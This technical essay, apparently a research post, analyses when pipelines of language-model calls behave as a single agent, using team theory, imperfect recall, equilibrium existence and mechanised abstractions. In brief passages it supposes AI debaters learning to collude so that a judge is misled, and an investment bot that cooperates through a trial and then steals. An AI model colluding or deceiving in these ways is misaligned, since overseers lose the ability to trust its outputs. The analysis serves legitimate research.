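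Jørgensen and colleagues analyze a game with the same structure, in which the two matching outcomes pay 2 and 1. If both agents play best responses, they can end up at either matching outcome, whereas a single agent would always choose the one that pays 2. The one-agent model therefore fails their test for a faithful abstraction.

The result changes if each agent chooses as if the others would adapt to its choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality. In the layout game, a call that reasons this way expects 10 from layout 1, because the other call would follow, and 6 from layout 0. Both calls therefore pick layout 1, as the one-agent model predicts. The goals and payoffs are the same as before, so whether two components with a common goal act as one agent can depend on how they reason about each other.

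### Team theory

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to study people who want the same outcome but act on different information. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (Detwarasiti and Shachter, 2005) adapts one of Marschak and Radner's examples, a shipyard with a new dock and an older, less efficient one. A supervisor first decides whether to move equipment from the new dock to the old one. Managers for the eastern and western markets then each receive an offer for a ship. Each manager sees the supervisor's decision and must accept or reject the offer without knowing the other manager's price. All three want to maximize the firm's profit.

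Team theory distinguishes two standards for the strategies of such a team. The strategies are *person-by-person satisfactory* if no member can raise the expected profit by changing only their own strategy. They are optimal if no change, by one member or several at once, would raise it. Detwarasiti and Shachter note that person-by-person satisfactory strategies are the same as Nash equilibria of a game in which every player has identical payoffs. Optimal strategies are always person-by-person satisfactory, but person-by-person satisfactory strategies may not be optimal. In the layout game, two calls that always pick layout 0 are person-by-person satisfactory but earn 4 less than they could.

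Trying every combination of strategies is the surest way to find the optimum. A decision with two options has two strategies if the member observes nothing and sixteen if the member can observe four situations. If each offer is either high or low, the shipyard has 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 combinations. The reader and the writer have four strategies each, which makes 16 combinations, few enough to check by hand. A component that reads free text has far too many strategies to list.

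A method that needs less computation improves one decision at a time until nothing changes. Detwarasiti and Shachter show that it can stop short of the optimum, just as tuning one component at a time can. They also describe versions that improve small groups of decisions together. A group of two would be enough to escape layout 0, but the method would have to search all the combinations within the group.

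In some teams the two standards coincide. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (2025) reports that researchers have found conditions for this in static teams, where no member's action affects what another member observes. The conditions involve properties such as convexity. If the layout game's score were a smooth surface with a single peak and no saddles, a team whose members could not improve alone would already be at the top. But the surface has two peaks, one at each matching choice. The reader and the writer also aren't a static team, because the writer observes the reader's note.

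Team theory also includes both models of a team: a game between players with identical payoffs, and one individual who forgets some of what they knew at earlier decisions. Detwarasiti and Shachter use the single individual, partly because the diagram then doesn't depend on who makes which decision. This suits their purpose of helping a team find good strategies before anyone acts. An operator who writes every prompt and script in a pipeline is in a similar position. The single-individual model is riskier for predicting the behavior of components that have each learned their own rule, because it assumes that someone has chosen all the rules jointly.

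### When the utilities differ

Now suppose the reader and the writer have different goals. For each product, the reader earns 1, minus 0.1 if it writes a warning. The writer earns 1 if it advises "buy" for a sound product or "don't buy" for a faulty one, and 0 otherwise. As before, eight in ten products are sound and the writer sees only the note.

| Reader's rule | Writer's rule | Reader earns | Writer earns | Total |
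|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "clear" | Always advise buying | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Always write "clear" | Follow the note | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Warn about faulty products | Always advise buying | 0.98 | 0.8 | 1.78 |
| Warn about faulty products | Follow the note | 0.98 | 1 | 1.98 |

As a separate player, the reader never warns, because a warning lowers its utility by 0.1 whatever the writer does. The writer then receives "clear" every time and does best by advising the user to buy, which is right for 80% of products. Every equilibrium of the split model therefore has a total of 1.8 and no warnings.

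A single agent that maximized the sum would warn about one product in five, because doing so loses 0.02 on average but gains 0.2 from better advice. The sum would then be 1.98, and a user who follows the advice would get an average payoff of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

Under Algorithm 2, this version of the pipeline clearly has two owners, because the reader's earnings have a terminal edge to the note and the writer's earnings have one to the advice. A modeler who merged the owners anyway would have to decide how to combine two scores that may not be in comparable units.

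The split model doesn't require that decision, because multiplying all of one player's earnings by the same positive number doesn't change its best responses. In the merged model, if the reader's earnings count *k* times as much as the writer's, warning adds 0.2 to the combined utility and subtracts 0.02*k*, so the merged agent warns only if *k* is below 10. If an operator rescaled the reader's reward from 1 point to 20, and the cost of a warning from 0.1 to 2, a separate reader would behave the same way. But if the modeler added the new scores together, the merged model would no longer predict warnings.

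### What could make the merged prediction right

Communication can be enough to coordinate components that have the same goal. If one call in the layout game announces that it will pick layout 1 and the other believes it, both do best by picking layout 1. By contrast, the reader could promise to warn about faulty products, but it would still earn more by writing "clear". A writer that understood the reader's incentives would therefore have no reason to believe the promise.

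Components that share a goal and agree on a plan can still fail to coordinate if their observations differ slightly. The forum post *Buridan's ass in coordination games* describes two players who each choose X or Y. Each gets 1 if both choose X, a varying amount if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. Before they know the amount, they can agree to choose Y whenever the amount is above 1, and X otherwise. If each player then observes the amount with a small independent error, one may see a value just above 1 and the other just below. When the true amount is exactly 1 and errors in either direction are equally likely, the players differ half the time and average 0.5, whereas a single agent with one observation would get 1.

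Two calls to the same model may coordinate without exchanging messages. If they receive the same prompt and the model always gives its most probable answer, they will pick the same layout, so only 10 and 6 remain possible. A model that took this into account would choose 10. Jørgensen and colleagues mention interaction between copies as one reason AI agents may need notions of rationality other than best response. The reader and the writer have different prompts and jobs, so this argument applies to them less directly.

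The operator can also change the rewards. If it added more than 0.1 to the reader's reward for each warning about a faulty product, the reader would warn about exactly those products whatever the writer did. The writer would then learn to follow the notes, and the pipeline would behave as the merged model predicts even though the two calls still had different goals.

Rewarding both calls with the sum of their original rewards is less reliable. The first row of the table is still an equilibrium under this reward, just as two calls that share the user's payoff can remain at 0.6. Starting from the second row is better, because the reader can then raise the total to 1.98 on its own. A writer based on a language model would probably start there, since it has already learned what the word "warning" means. It might not if the operator had earlier trained it alongside a reader whose warnings were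 random.

Joint training on the final result is the most direct way to make the two calls act together. Wang and colleagues tested it on their pipeline of captions and pictures, which succeeded 32% of the time before training. Training only the image generator raised the success rate to 38%, training only the language model to 65%, and training both to 73%.

They also tested a pipeline of two small language models. The first drafts an answer, and the second sees the question and the draft and writes the final version. A stronger model compared the results with preferred answers from a dataset.

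| Training | Win rate against the preferred answers |
|---|---|
| None, prompts only | 12.8% |
| Only the first model, on preferences about the final answer | 16.0% |
| Each model separately, on its own preferences | 16.6% |
| Only the second model, on preferences about the final answer | 18.1% |
| Both models jointly, on preferences about the final answer | 19.8% |

The order of these results fits the idea that components trained together come closer to a single agent. Joint training beat separate training by 3.2 percentage points, or only about six of the 193 test questions. Wang and colleagues expect a larger gap in pipelines whose components have more distinct roles, as the reader and the writer do. Their experiments show that joint training improves a pipeline, but they can't show how far the result is from the best joint choice, which is unknown for these tasks.

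Joint training can still settle on the worse option. Suppose each training step moves both calls in the layout game slightly in whichever direction raises the expected score. If both start out picking layout 1 with probability below 0.375, both probabilities fall and the score ends up at 6.

The whole-run comparisons that Wang and colleagues use can avoid this problem, since preferring a page entirely in layout 1 to one entirely in layout 0 makes layout 1 more likely in both calls at once. But the training data must contain a page entirely in layout 1. For one version of the method, they prove that the trained pipeline matches the preferences exactly under idealized conditions. One condition is that every combination of intermediate and final outputs has some chance of appearing in the data. A reader that never warns produces no runs in which a warning leads to better advice, so the operator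 would have to create some, for example by telling the reader in its prompt to warn about faulty products.

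## What if the components do not share what they know?

The reader sees the test report and writes a note, and the writer sees only that note when it gives the advice. If we relabel both decisions as belonging to one player, that player knows what the report shows when it writes the note but no longer knows it when it gives the advice. Game theorists call this imperfect recall.

Fox and colleagues define perfect recall in terms of information links. A player has perfect recall if its decisions can follow an order in which each one has links from all the earlier decisions and from everything the player observed at them:

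$$\mathrm{Pa}(D_j) \cup \{D_j\} \subseteq \mathrm{Pa}(D_k) \quad \text{whenever } j < k$$

Here Pa(D) is the set of nodes with information links into D. In the product pipeline, the note comes before the advice, so perfect recall would require links into the advice from both the report and the note, but the link from the report is missing.

Although software can store whatever it reads, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that designers often have reasons to make AI systems forget, or to build them in ways that have the same effect. For example, a distributed system may have to act in one place before learning what happened in another. Model calls with separate context windows (the text each call can read) are in the same position.

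### What forgetting costs

In the product pipeline as it stands, forgetting the report does not lower the payoff, because the report shows only whether the product is sound, and a one-word note can convey that. If the user follows the advice, a merged player that aims to maximize the user's payoff therefore still reaches 0.8, the same as if the writer had read the report.

Now suppose the operator adds a tool that shortens every note before the writer sees it, and the tool drops half of the warnings at random, leaving those notes to read "clear". The writer now sees "clear" for all the sound products (80% of the total) and half of the faulty ones (another 10%). The best plan is still to write honest notes and follow whatever arrives, but the user's average payoff falls to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

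A modeler can easily miss this loss, because it is natural to let a merged agent use everything that any of its components knows. Here, that adds an information link from the report to the advice, so the diagram predicts 0.8. The real pipeline can't reach that figure unless the operator puts the report in the writer's prompt.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures such gaps by dividing a player's payoff with perfect recall by its payoff without it. For the pipeline with the shortening tool, this ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. Perfect recall gives the player back only what it once knew. In one of the paper's examples, a player can get at most 2/3 with imperfect recall and 3/2 with perfect recall. If the player also sees the result of a chance event that it never observed in the original game, it can get 2, but part of that gain comes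 from new information rather than memory. A modeler of the product pipeline would wrongly count new information as recall if the test report were sometimes wrong and the diagram had a link from soundness itself to the advice.

Berker and colleagues prove that imperfect recall lowers the utility of a single, optimal player only if the game has chance events or the player can't tell whether it has already acted. The layout game from the previous section has neither feature, so a single owner of both calls would lose nothing, even though neither call sees the other's pick. With the shortening tool, the pipeline has relevant chance events, because the writer can't know in advance which products are faulty or which warnings the tool will drop.

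If a model writes the summary, what it keeps may itself be a decision. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* allows for this in models with one agent. The diagram includes how the agent forms memories and any penalty for remembering, and the modeler does not have to assume that the agent updates its beliefs ideally. In the product pipeline, keeping every warning is worth 0.1 per product. If processing the longer notes reduces the payoff by more than that, a player that also controlled the summary would do better to omit the warnings.

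### Identical calls

The reader and the writer do different jobs with different prompts. Other pipelines send the same prompt to the same model several times, for instance in a loop that repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Fox and colleagues use separate terms for the two situations:

- A player is *forgetful* if it loses an observation, or the outcome of an earlier decision, between two decisions that have separate decision rules.
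- A player is *absent-minded* if it can't tell whether it has already made a decision at all.

Without mechanism nodes, the diagrams for a forgetful player and an absent-minded player can look identical. With them, the forgetful player has a separate decision-rule node for each decision, while the absent-minded player has one decision-rule node with arrows to at least two decisions. Each of those arrows represents an independent draw from the same rule.

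The standard example of absent-mindedness, from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, is a driver on a highway with two exits that look alike. Taking the first exit pays 0, taking the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. Since the driver can't tell the exits apart, they leave with the same probability *e* at each one. The expected payoff is

$$4(1-e)e + (1-e)^2 = (1-e)(1+3e)$$

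This is highest at *e* = 1/3, where it equals 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. A driver with a deterministic rule either always exits and gets 0 or never exits and gets 1. Tossing a coin before the trip to choose between these two plans doesn't help, because the average of 0 and 1 can't exceed 1.

An editing loop could have the same payoffs. Suppose an orchestrator asks a model whether to publish a product page or revise it again, and nothing in the prompt indicates how many revisions have been made. Publishing the first draft scores 0, and publishing after one revision scores 4. After a second revision the orchestrator publishes automatically, but the page has lost useful detail and scores 1. The best rule is to publish with probability 1/3 each time. A model that always gives its most probable answer can't score more than 1.

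Adding "first round" or "second round" to the prompt would solve the problem. The model can then revise in the first round, publish in the second and score 4. The same weights still produce the answers in both rounds, but because the prompts now always differ between rounds, the weights can contain a separate rule for each.

The same reasoning applies to a reader and a writer that share weights. If one prompt begins "you are the reader" and the other "you are the writer", the prompt identifies the role in each call, so the merged player is not absent-minded. It is still forgetful, because the writer's role prompt doesn't include what was in the report. Fox and colleagues let two decisions share a rule only if both have the same possible actions and observations, and calls with different roles usually fail this condition anyway.

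More generally, a player that always knows how many moves have taken place can't be absent-minded. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, call games with this property *timeable*. A step counter in every prompt would provide it. A diagram with separate rules assumes that the model can keep its roles apart, but with shared weights, training the model as a reader may also change how it behaves as a writer.

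Copies of a model can also act at the same time. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe a recommendation system whose copies run on many phones and can't exchange data during the day. The operator wants to learn which content people like. Under a deterministic rule, every phone would show the same content and the operator would learn little, so the copies do better by randomizing. Fox and colleagues also find absent-mindedness in Markov games, where players move between states over many time steps. A player whose policy depends only on the current state applies the same rule at every step. So does a model that an orchestrator calls repeatedly without any history.

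Removing absent-mindedness doesn't always help, because other players may respond to the change. In another example from Berker and colleagues, Alice decides whether to trust an investment bot with her money after a free trial. If the bot tries to cheat during the trial, it gets caught and the game ends. A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over does best by cooperating throughout, so Alice trusts it and both gain. A bot with perfect recall would cooperate during the trial and then steal the money. Alice anticipates this and doesn't trust it, which leaves both worse off.

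### Shared and separate randomness

The driver has to randomize separately at each exit. Other players need to randomize once and apply the result to all their decisions, so a modeler has to say which kind of randomness the pipeline provides. Fox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of policy:

- Under a *behavioral policy*, the player randomizes independently at each decision.
- Under a *mixed policy*, the player randomizes once at the start among complete deterministic plans and then follows the plan it has drawn.

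A mixed policy adds a node to the diagram for the initial draw, with information links to all of the player's decisions. A pipeline's orchestrator could implement this draw by generating a random number and including it in every prompt. Most pipelines don't, and each call samples its answer independently, so behavioral policies are the natural default.

A variation on the game of matching pennies shows how much a shared random number can help. In the standard game, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Bob wins 1 from Alice if their choices differ and loses 1 to her if they match. In the variation, Bob submits his choice in advance and has to confirm it later, after forgetting what it was. If his two moves disagree, he forfeits and loses 1.

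Suppose Bob's first move is heads with probability *p* and his second is heads with probability *q*. His expected payoff is

$$2pq - 1 \text{ if Alice plays tails}, \qquad 2(1-p)(1-q) - 1 \text{ if Alice plays heads}$$

The product of *pq* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1/16, so *pq* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) can't both exceed 1/4. When Bob randomizes each move separately, the best payoff he can guarantee is therefore 2 × 1/4 − 1 = −0.5, which he gets by tossing a fair coin for each move. If he tosses one coin and uses the result for both moves, he never forfeits and guarantees a payoff of 0.

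This game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioral policies. Whatever Alice's policy is, she plays one side no more than half the time. Bob can get at least 0 by choosing that side for both his moves, so he would get at least 0 in any equilibrium. But whatever *p* and *q* he chooses, Alice has a reply that holds him to −0.5 or less.

Two calls in an online marketplace could face the same problem. Each call picks one of two fraud checks to run on a new seller, and a dishonest seller tries to guess which check is coming. If the calls pick different checks, neither check finishes and the seller gets through. Putting the same secret random number in both prompts would raise the payoff the calls can guarantee from −0.5 to 0.

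The shared number helps only because the seller adapts. Fox and colleagues prove that if the other players' policies are fixed, a player that is not absent-minded always has a deterministic plan that does at least as well as any behavioral policy. With perfect recall, every mixed policy has an equivalent behavioral policy and vice versa (Kuhn's theorem), so it makes no difference whether the player randomizes once or at each decision.

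Researchers disagree about whether to allow a merged player shared randomness. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed policies out of their 2024 analysis because these policies let one coin toss affect several decisions, which implies a form of memory. Fox and colleagues consider mixed policies natural for teams, since the members can agree on a random seed before they separate.

Carminati and colleagues apply relabelling to game trees in which teams face an opponent. They replace each team with a coordinator who makes all its decisions and receives the sum of its members' payoffs, and they leave unchanged what is visible at each decision. In their main example, a chance event sets a bit to 0 or 1. One team member sees the bit and sends a one-bit message that everyone can read. A teammate and an opponent then each guess the original bit. The team wins 1 if the teammate is right and the opponent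 is wrong, and otherwise loses 1.

If the teammates have no shared randomness, anything the teammate learns from the message also helps the opponent, and the team can guarantee only −1/2. If they share a secret coin toss, the sender can transmit the true bit after heads and the opposite bit after tails, and the teammate can use the toss to recover the true bit. The teammate is then always right, the opponent is right half the time, and the team averages 0. A pipeline would have the same problem if an outsider could read its internal messages, and shared secret randomness could solve it there too.

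Players with different utilities can share randomness too. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator randomly draws a deterministic policy for each player and recommends it, and no player can gain by deviating from it. An orchestrator could act as the mediator. Fox and colleagues also define a version for MAIDs in which the mediator reveals each recommendation only when the player must make that decision.

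A job market in which half the workers are hard-working and the rest are lazy illustrates the difference. Each worker can send one of two signals, which cost nothing. A job is worth 4 to a hard-working worker and 6 to a lazy one. The firm gets 10 from hiring a hard-working worker, 0 from hiring a lazy one and 6 from hiring nobody. In every ordinary correlated equilibrium the firm hires nobody, so the worker gets 0 and the firm gets 6.

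Now suppose the mediator chooses one of the signals at random, reveals it only to hard-working workers, and advises the firm to hire anyone who sends it. Lazy workers guess the right signal half the time, so two thirds of the workers who send it are hard-working. Hiring them gives the firm 20/3 on average, which is more than 6. The worker's average payoff rises to 3.5 and the firm's to 6.5, even though the mediator hasn't changed what either of them wants.

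### Which equilibria exist

Fox and colleagues collect the conditions that guarantee a Nash equilibrium. These conditions concern cycles of decision rules, in which the best choice of each rule depends on another rule in the cycle.

| Condition | Equilibrium that always exists |
|---|---|
| Sufficient information: no circle among the decision rules of all players together | One in deterministic policies |
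| Sufficient recall: no circle among any single player's own decision rules | One in behavioral policies |
| No condition | One in mixed policies |

Sufficient recall is weaker than perfect recall. Giving the writer the test report along with the shortened note would remove the circular dependence between the reader's rule and the writer's, but the merged player would still lack perfect recall, because the writer couldn't see the original note.

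In a split model, each player makes only one decision, so no player's own rules can form a circle. Such a model always has an equilibrium in behavioral policies, but assigning several decisions to one player can remove that guarantee. If Bob's two moves in matching pennies belonged to two players with the same payoff, there would be an equilibrium in which they and Alice all tossed fair coins. Bob's two players would average −0.5, and neither could improve on this alone. Once one player owns both moves, he can raise his average to 0 by playing heads twice, so the equilibrium disappears. The problem arises only when a merged player faces other players, because a merged player alone in the game always has a best behavioral policy.

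Forgetful Bob is also a problem for Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that sufficient recall could separate agents that share a utility, such as the human and the robot in the assistance game. Bob is one person with a bad memory, but the test would split him into two agents because his best first move depends on how he will make the second, and vice versa.

The test would need more work to handle identical calls. As Fox and colleagues point out, the definition of sufficient recall assumes that each decision-rule node controls only one decision, and an absent-minded player violates this assumption. Sufficient recall is probably more useful for finding where components need to coordinate than for counting agents.

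### How hard it is to find the best plan

A merged model usually predicts that the pipeline will follow the merged player's best policy. If that player has perfect recall and there are no other players, an algorithm can find this policy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. With imperfect recall, finding it is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to solve every case quickly. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that the problem remains NP-hard even without absent-mindedness, in game trees only three moves deep with three actions at each decision.

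Adding other players makes the problem harder. Even deciding whether a behavioral equilibrium exists is difficult, because it involves searching for policies that no player can improve on by deviating. Tewolde and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that an approximate version of this question is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ, a class that researchers believe is harder than NP. For MAIDs, Fox and colleagues show that the exact question is NEXPTIME-hard, so the time needed grows at least exponentially in the worst case. A MAID can be far smaller than the corresponding game tree, so there is more to compute relative to the size of the input.

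Fox and colleagues also study the narrower question of whether a player can get more than a given amount of utility while the other players' policies stay fixed. This problem is NP-complete even if the graph is close to a tree. They conclude that it is generally manageable only if probabilities in the network are easy to compute and the player has few decisions.

A mixed policy takes more numbers to specify than a behavioral one. For the merged reader and writer, a behavioral policy needs four probabilities, one for each report the reader may see and one for each note the writer may see. A mixed policy assigns a probability to each of the 16 combinations of deterministic rules, so it needs 15 independent numbers.

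Shared randomness can nevertheless make the search easier. For timeable games between two teams with opposite payoffs, Carminati and colleagues prove that finding the best guaranteed payoff with shared randomness is complete for a class called Δ₂ᴾ, while the version with separate randomness is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Researchers believe that Δ₂ᴾ is the easier class. For the version with shared randomness, the size of their representation grows roughly as

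$$|\mathcal{H}|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

where |𝓗| is the number of positions in the game tree, *b* is the largest number of actions at any decision, and *k* measures how much the team members' information differs. Separate context windows can raise *k*, and free text makes *b* enormous, so a modeler would have to reduce messages to a few categories before using such a method.

The operator may also want to know which facts to pass between calls when prompt space is limited. Berker and colleagues study a similar problem, in which someone can restore only part of a player's lost memory. Choosing the best part to restore is NP-hard, even if the optimal strategy for each choice could be found instantly.

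Researchers often settle for policies that no small adjustment would noticeably improve. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, compared methods on 61 problems, including some that represent tests an AI agent can't distinguish from real use. A commercial solver that looks for the true optimum converged on only 28% of the problems, mostly within a limit of four hours. A variant of regret matching, which shifts probability toward actions that would have done better so far, reached its less demanding target on 90%. In the main comparison, regret matching also found the optimum on the problems where the solver had established it.

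That record is encouraging, but Tewolde and colleagues also construct a problem on which regret matching and the gradient methods they tested end up arbitrarily far below the optimum. The equilibrium at 6 in the layout game is a milder example of getting stuck below the optimum. A modeler who uses the merged player's best policy as a forecast assumes that the pipeline's training or design has avoided such outcomes.

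## When is a one-agent model faithful to the pipeline?

A modeler can test a forecast like this without deciding whether the calls share a goal or a memory. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as one agent if a model with a single rational player correctly predicts what the group does, including after changes. Many philosophers require more, such as members who form shared intentions or keep track of one another's beliefs. The behavioral test suits pipelines because engineers can observe a call's output far more easily than anything like an intention.

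### Rationality relations

The test starts from a definition of a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues define a utility as a function of the variables in the graph that need not have its own node. They give the example of two agents, one of which wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and the other as few. A causal model requires that one utility node can be changed while the other stays fixed, but separate nodes for these two utilities would be logically linked, making this impossible.

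A *rationality relation* describes how a player with a given utility might behave. For each context, meaning a setting of all the other mechanisms, it lists the decision rules that the player could rationally adopt. Under best response, the list for context *c* contains the rules with the highest expected utility:

$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{BR}}(c) = \arg\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,c}[U]$$

A node is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility, if the rule it adopts is on the list in every context. Suppose a writer earns 1 for correct advice and works with a reader that always writes "clear". After "clear", every rule on the list advises buying if 80% of products are sound, and advises against it if only 30% are. A writer that would advise buying in both cases is therefore not a best-response agent with this utility, even if its advice looks perfect in today's logs.

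Other relations are possible. For models trained by small adjustments, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest a list that also includes rules slightly worse than the best one. A looser relation makes it easier to count as an agent.

Any behavior maximizes a constant utility, so a non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least two contexts. Something that adapts aimlessly can still meet this requirement. Suppose developers reword the writer's prompt whenever they change the search tool, and the new wording happens to alter the advice. The writer's rule now responds to another mechanism and still maximizes a constant utility, so the writer counts as a non-trivial agent. Calling it one is useful only if the modeler also names a utility that the writer could have failed to maximize.

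### Matching a coarse model to a detailed one

The second part of the test compares the split model with the merged one. In the earlier example, the reader loses 0.1 for each warning and the writer earns 1 for correct advice. If the operator adds a bonus of 0.3 for each warning about a faulty product, the reader warns about exactly those products and the writer follows its notes.

To compare this pipeline with a single player who receives the sum of the two payoffs, the modeler first matches the nodes of the two models. Soundness is a node in both, the note and the advice together become one "answer" node, and the two payoffs become one total. The modeler can leave out the test report, which only repeats whether the product is sound.

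We next define a translation of values, written τ. Here it combines the note "clear" and the advice "buy" into the single answer ("clear", "buy") and adds the payoffs.

The modeler also needs a translation of interventions, ω, which turns changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the coarse ones. A new reader rule and a new writer rule together become a new answer rule, and a new bonus becomes a new table of total payoffs. The modeler may leave some changes untranslated. A change to the reader's rule alone never has a translation, because ω translates the rules behind a coarse node only as a complete set. A merged model can therefore pass the test without showing what happens if the operator replaces only one of the two calls.

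The coarse model is a *mechanised abstraction* of the detailed one if the following equation holds for every translatable intervention *y*, including the case of no intervention at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_{S(\tilde{M};\,y)}\big(\tau(V)\big) \;=\; \mathbb{P}_{S(\tilde{M}^*;\,\omega(y))}\big(V^*\big)$$

On the left, the modeler makes the change in the detailed model and finds every solution, meaning every way the mechanisms can be consistent with one another. Each solution gives a probability distribution over the detailed variables V, which the modeler translates into a distribution over the coarse values. On the right, the modeler translates the change first, then applies it to the coarse model and finds the solutions there. The two sets of distributions must be identical.

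With the bonus at 0.3, both models predict ("clear", "buy") for sound products and ("warning", "don't buy") for faulty ones. They agree at any bonus above 0.1. If the operator removes the bonus, the real reader stops warning and the writer advises buying everything, while the merged player still advises against faulty products. The merged model therefore passes if the modeler considers only bonuses between 0.2 and 0.5, and fails if the range includes 0. A merged model can pass even when the two calls have different goals, as long as their rewards lead them to act as one player would.

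In a *strong* mechanised abstraction, every setting of the coarse mechanisms must also correspond to some change in the detailed model. The merged player could break this condition because it sees whether the product is sound when it chooses both the note and the advice. It could write "clear" in every note and still advise against faulty products. No pair of real calls could do this, because the writer sees only the note. The modeler has to remove such rules from the merged player's options for the abstraction to be strong.

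### The layout game under the test

A one-agent model of two calls with the same goal can be unfaithful, as in the layout game. In the version that Jørgensen and colleagues analyze, which leaves out random choices, the detailed model has two solutions and the merged model has one. A set of two distributions can't equal a set of one, so the equation fails even without an intervention.

In this framework each mechanism is a function of the others, so a single player facing fixed payoffs has exactly one solution. A pipeline that could settle into two different patterns of behavior therefore fails the exact test, whatever utility we give the merged player.

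The merged model can succeed if the calls use first mover rationality, where each chooses as if the other would adapt. Formally, each call has a *belief model*, which lists the other nodes it takes to be agents and the utilities it thinks they have. The call considers every combination of choices in which those agents play best responses, then plays its own part in the one it prefers. With accurate beliefs, both calls choose the better layout, and Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the merged model is then a strong mechanised abstraction. If one call takes the other for a fixed script that always uses layout 0, it will also choose layout 0.

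If both matching layouts tied at 10, either choice would be rational for each call, and the calls could choose different layouts. A merged player would never do this, so the conclusion holds for every possible score only if the calls break ties in the same way.

All of this compares states in which every mechanism has settled. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not capture cases where several learning agents cycle through strategies without ever settling. A pipeline might behave this way if its operator retrains both calls every week on each other's latest outputs.

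### A pipeline of frozen parts

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition 16, that can rule out agency at the coarse level. Suppose a coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction of a detailed one. A node in the coarse model is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- The mechanisms of the detailed nodes behind it stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
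- The translation preserves every distinction in what the coarse node observes.

The proof compares any two contexts of the coarse node. Because the abstraction is strong, each context results from some change to the detailed model. The frozen parts follow the same rules in both contexts, so the same inputs lead to the same outputs. The translation preserves all information about those inputs, so the coarse node also responds to them in the same way in both contexts and therefore never adapts.

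A variation on the product pipeline shows why the translation has to preserve distinctions. Suppose the test report separates minor faults from severe ones, and a fixed script warns only about severe ones. If the share of faulty products with severe faults rises from 50% to 80%, the share of faulty products that the script warns about rises by the same amount. In a coarse model that records only whether a product is sound or faulty, the script would appear to become more cautious as the faults got worse, even though its rule hasn't changed.

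The proof also assumes that the modeler has not left out an adapting part that feeds the frozen ones. Suppose one call learns to predict the reward for each of two possible answers, and a fixed script outputs the answer with the higher prediction. The rules for matching nodes allow the modeler to drop the predicting call and keep only the output and the reward, much as a modeler can drop the critic from an actor-critic system. The output in the coarse model then changes whenever the rewards do, so it is a non-trivial agent even though the script never changes. An engineer who relies on the proposition should check every part that influences the answer, including parts the coarse graph omits.

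If every part is frozen, connecting more of them can't produce a new agent in this sense. Adaptation has to come from somewhere else, such as retraining, a program that searches for better prompts, or the developers. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) makes the role of training explicit by deriving agent diagrams from models of learning over time. The derived diagram describes the system after learning has converged.

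The proposition offers limited reassurance about safety. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help show that models in a debate, where two models argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth, have not formed a collective agent with another goal. But two debaters might learn during training to go easy on each other, and once frozen, they would satisfy the proposition while continuing to collude. The proposition also covers a frozen language model that responds cleverly to new information in its prompt, as long as the diagram represents that information as an observation.

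### Countries as approximate agents

Few real systems will satisfy the equation exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version in a simulation. It has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and suffers from the world total. In the detailed model, every citizen is a player. In the coarse model, each country *c* is a single player that chooses its pollution *q*<sub>c</sub> to maximize a utility of the same form, where *Q* is the world total:

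$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives each country's pollution in equilibrium:

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q$$

The interventions reduce how much individual citizens benefit from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 random interventions to translate these changes into new values of *A*<sub>c</sub>/*B*<sub>c</sub> for the five countries, then tested it on another 500. Their baseline forecast always predicts the original pollution levels.

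They compared three voting systems. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Median voting picks the median of the levels that citizens prefer. Under random dictatorship, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the whole country.

| Voting system | Change in error from baseline | Average error, baseline | Average error, one agent per country |
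|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |

These errors are sums over the five countries. For scale, the simulation's average parameters imply a world total of about 8.3 before any intervention under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting.

The one-agent model is exact for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, because adding up citizens' utilities gives a country utility of the same form. The remaining error of 0.062 therefore comes from the learned translation. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its small error is an empirical result.

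The result for random dictators is harder to interpret. In any single draw, each country behaves exactly like one agent, the citizen who was drawn. The draw affects pollution more than the interventions do, which is why even the baseline has an error of 4.645. The coarse model gives one forecast for each intervention, so its forecast can't vary with which citizen is drawn. A model in which each country's preferences were random might do much better if the test compared whole distributions, as the exact definition does.

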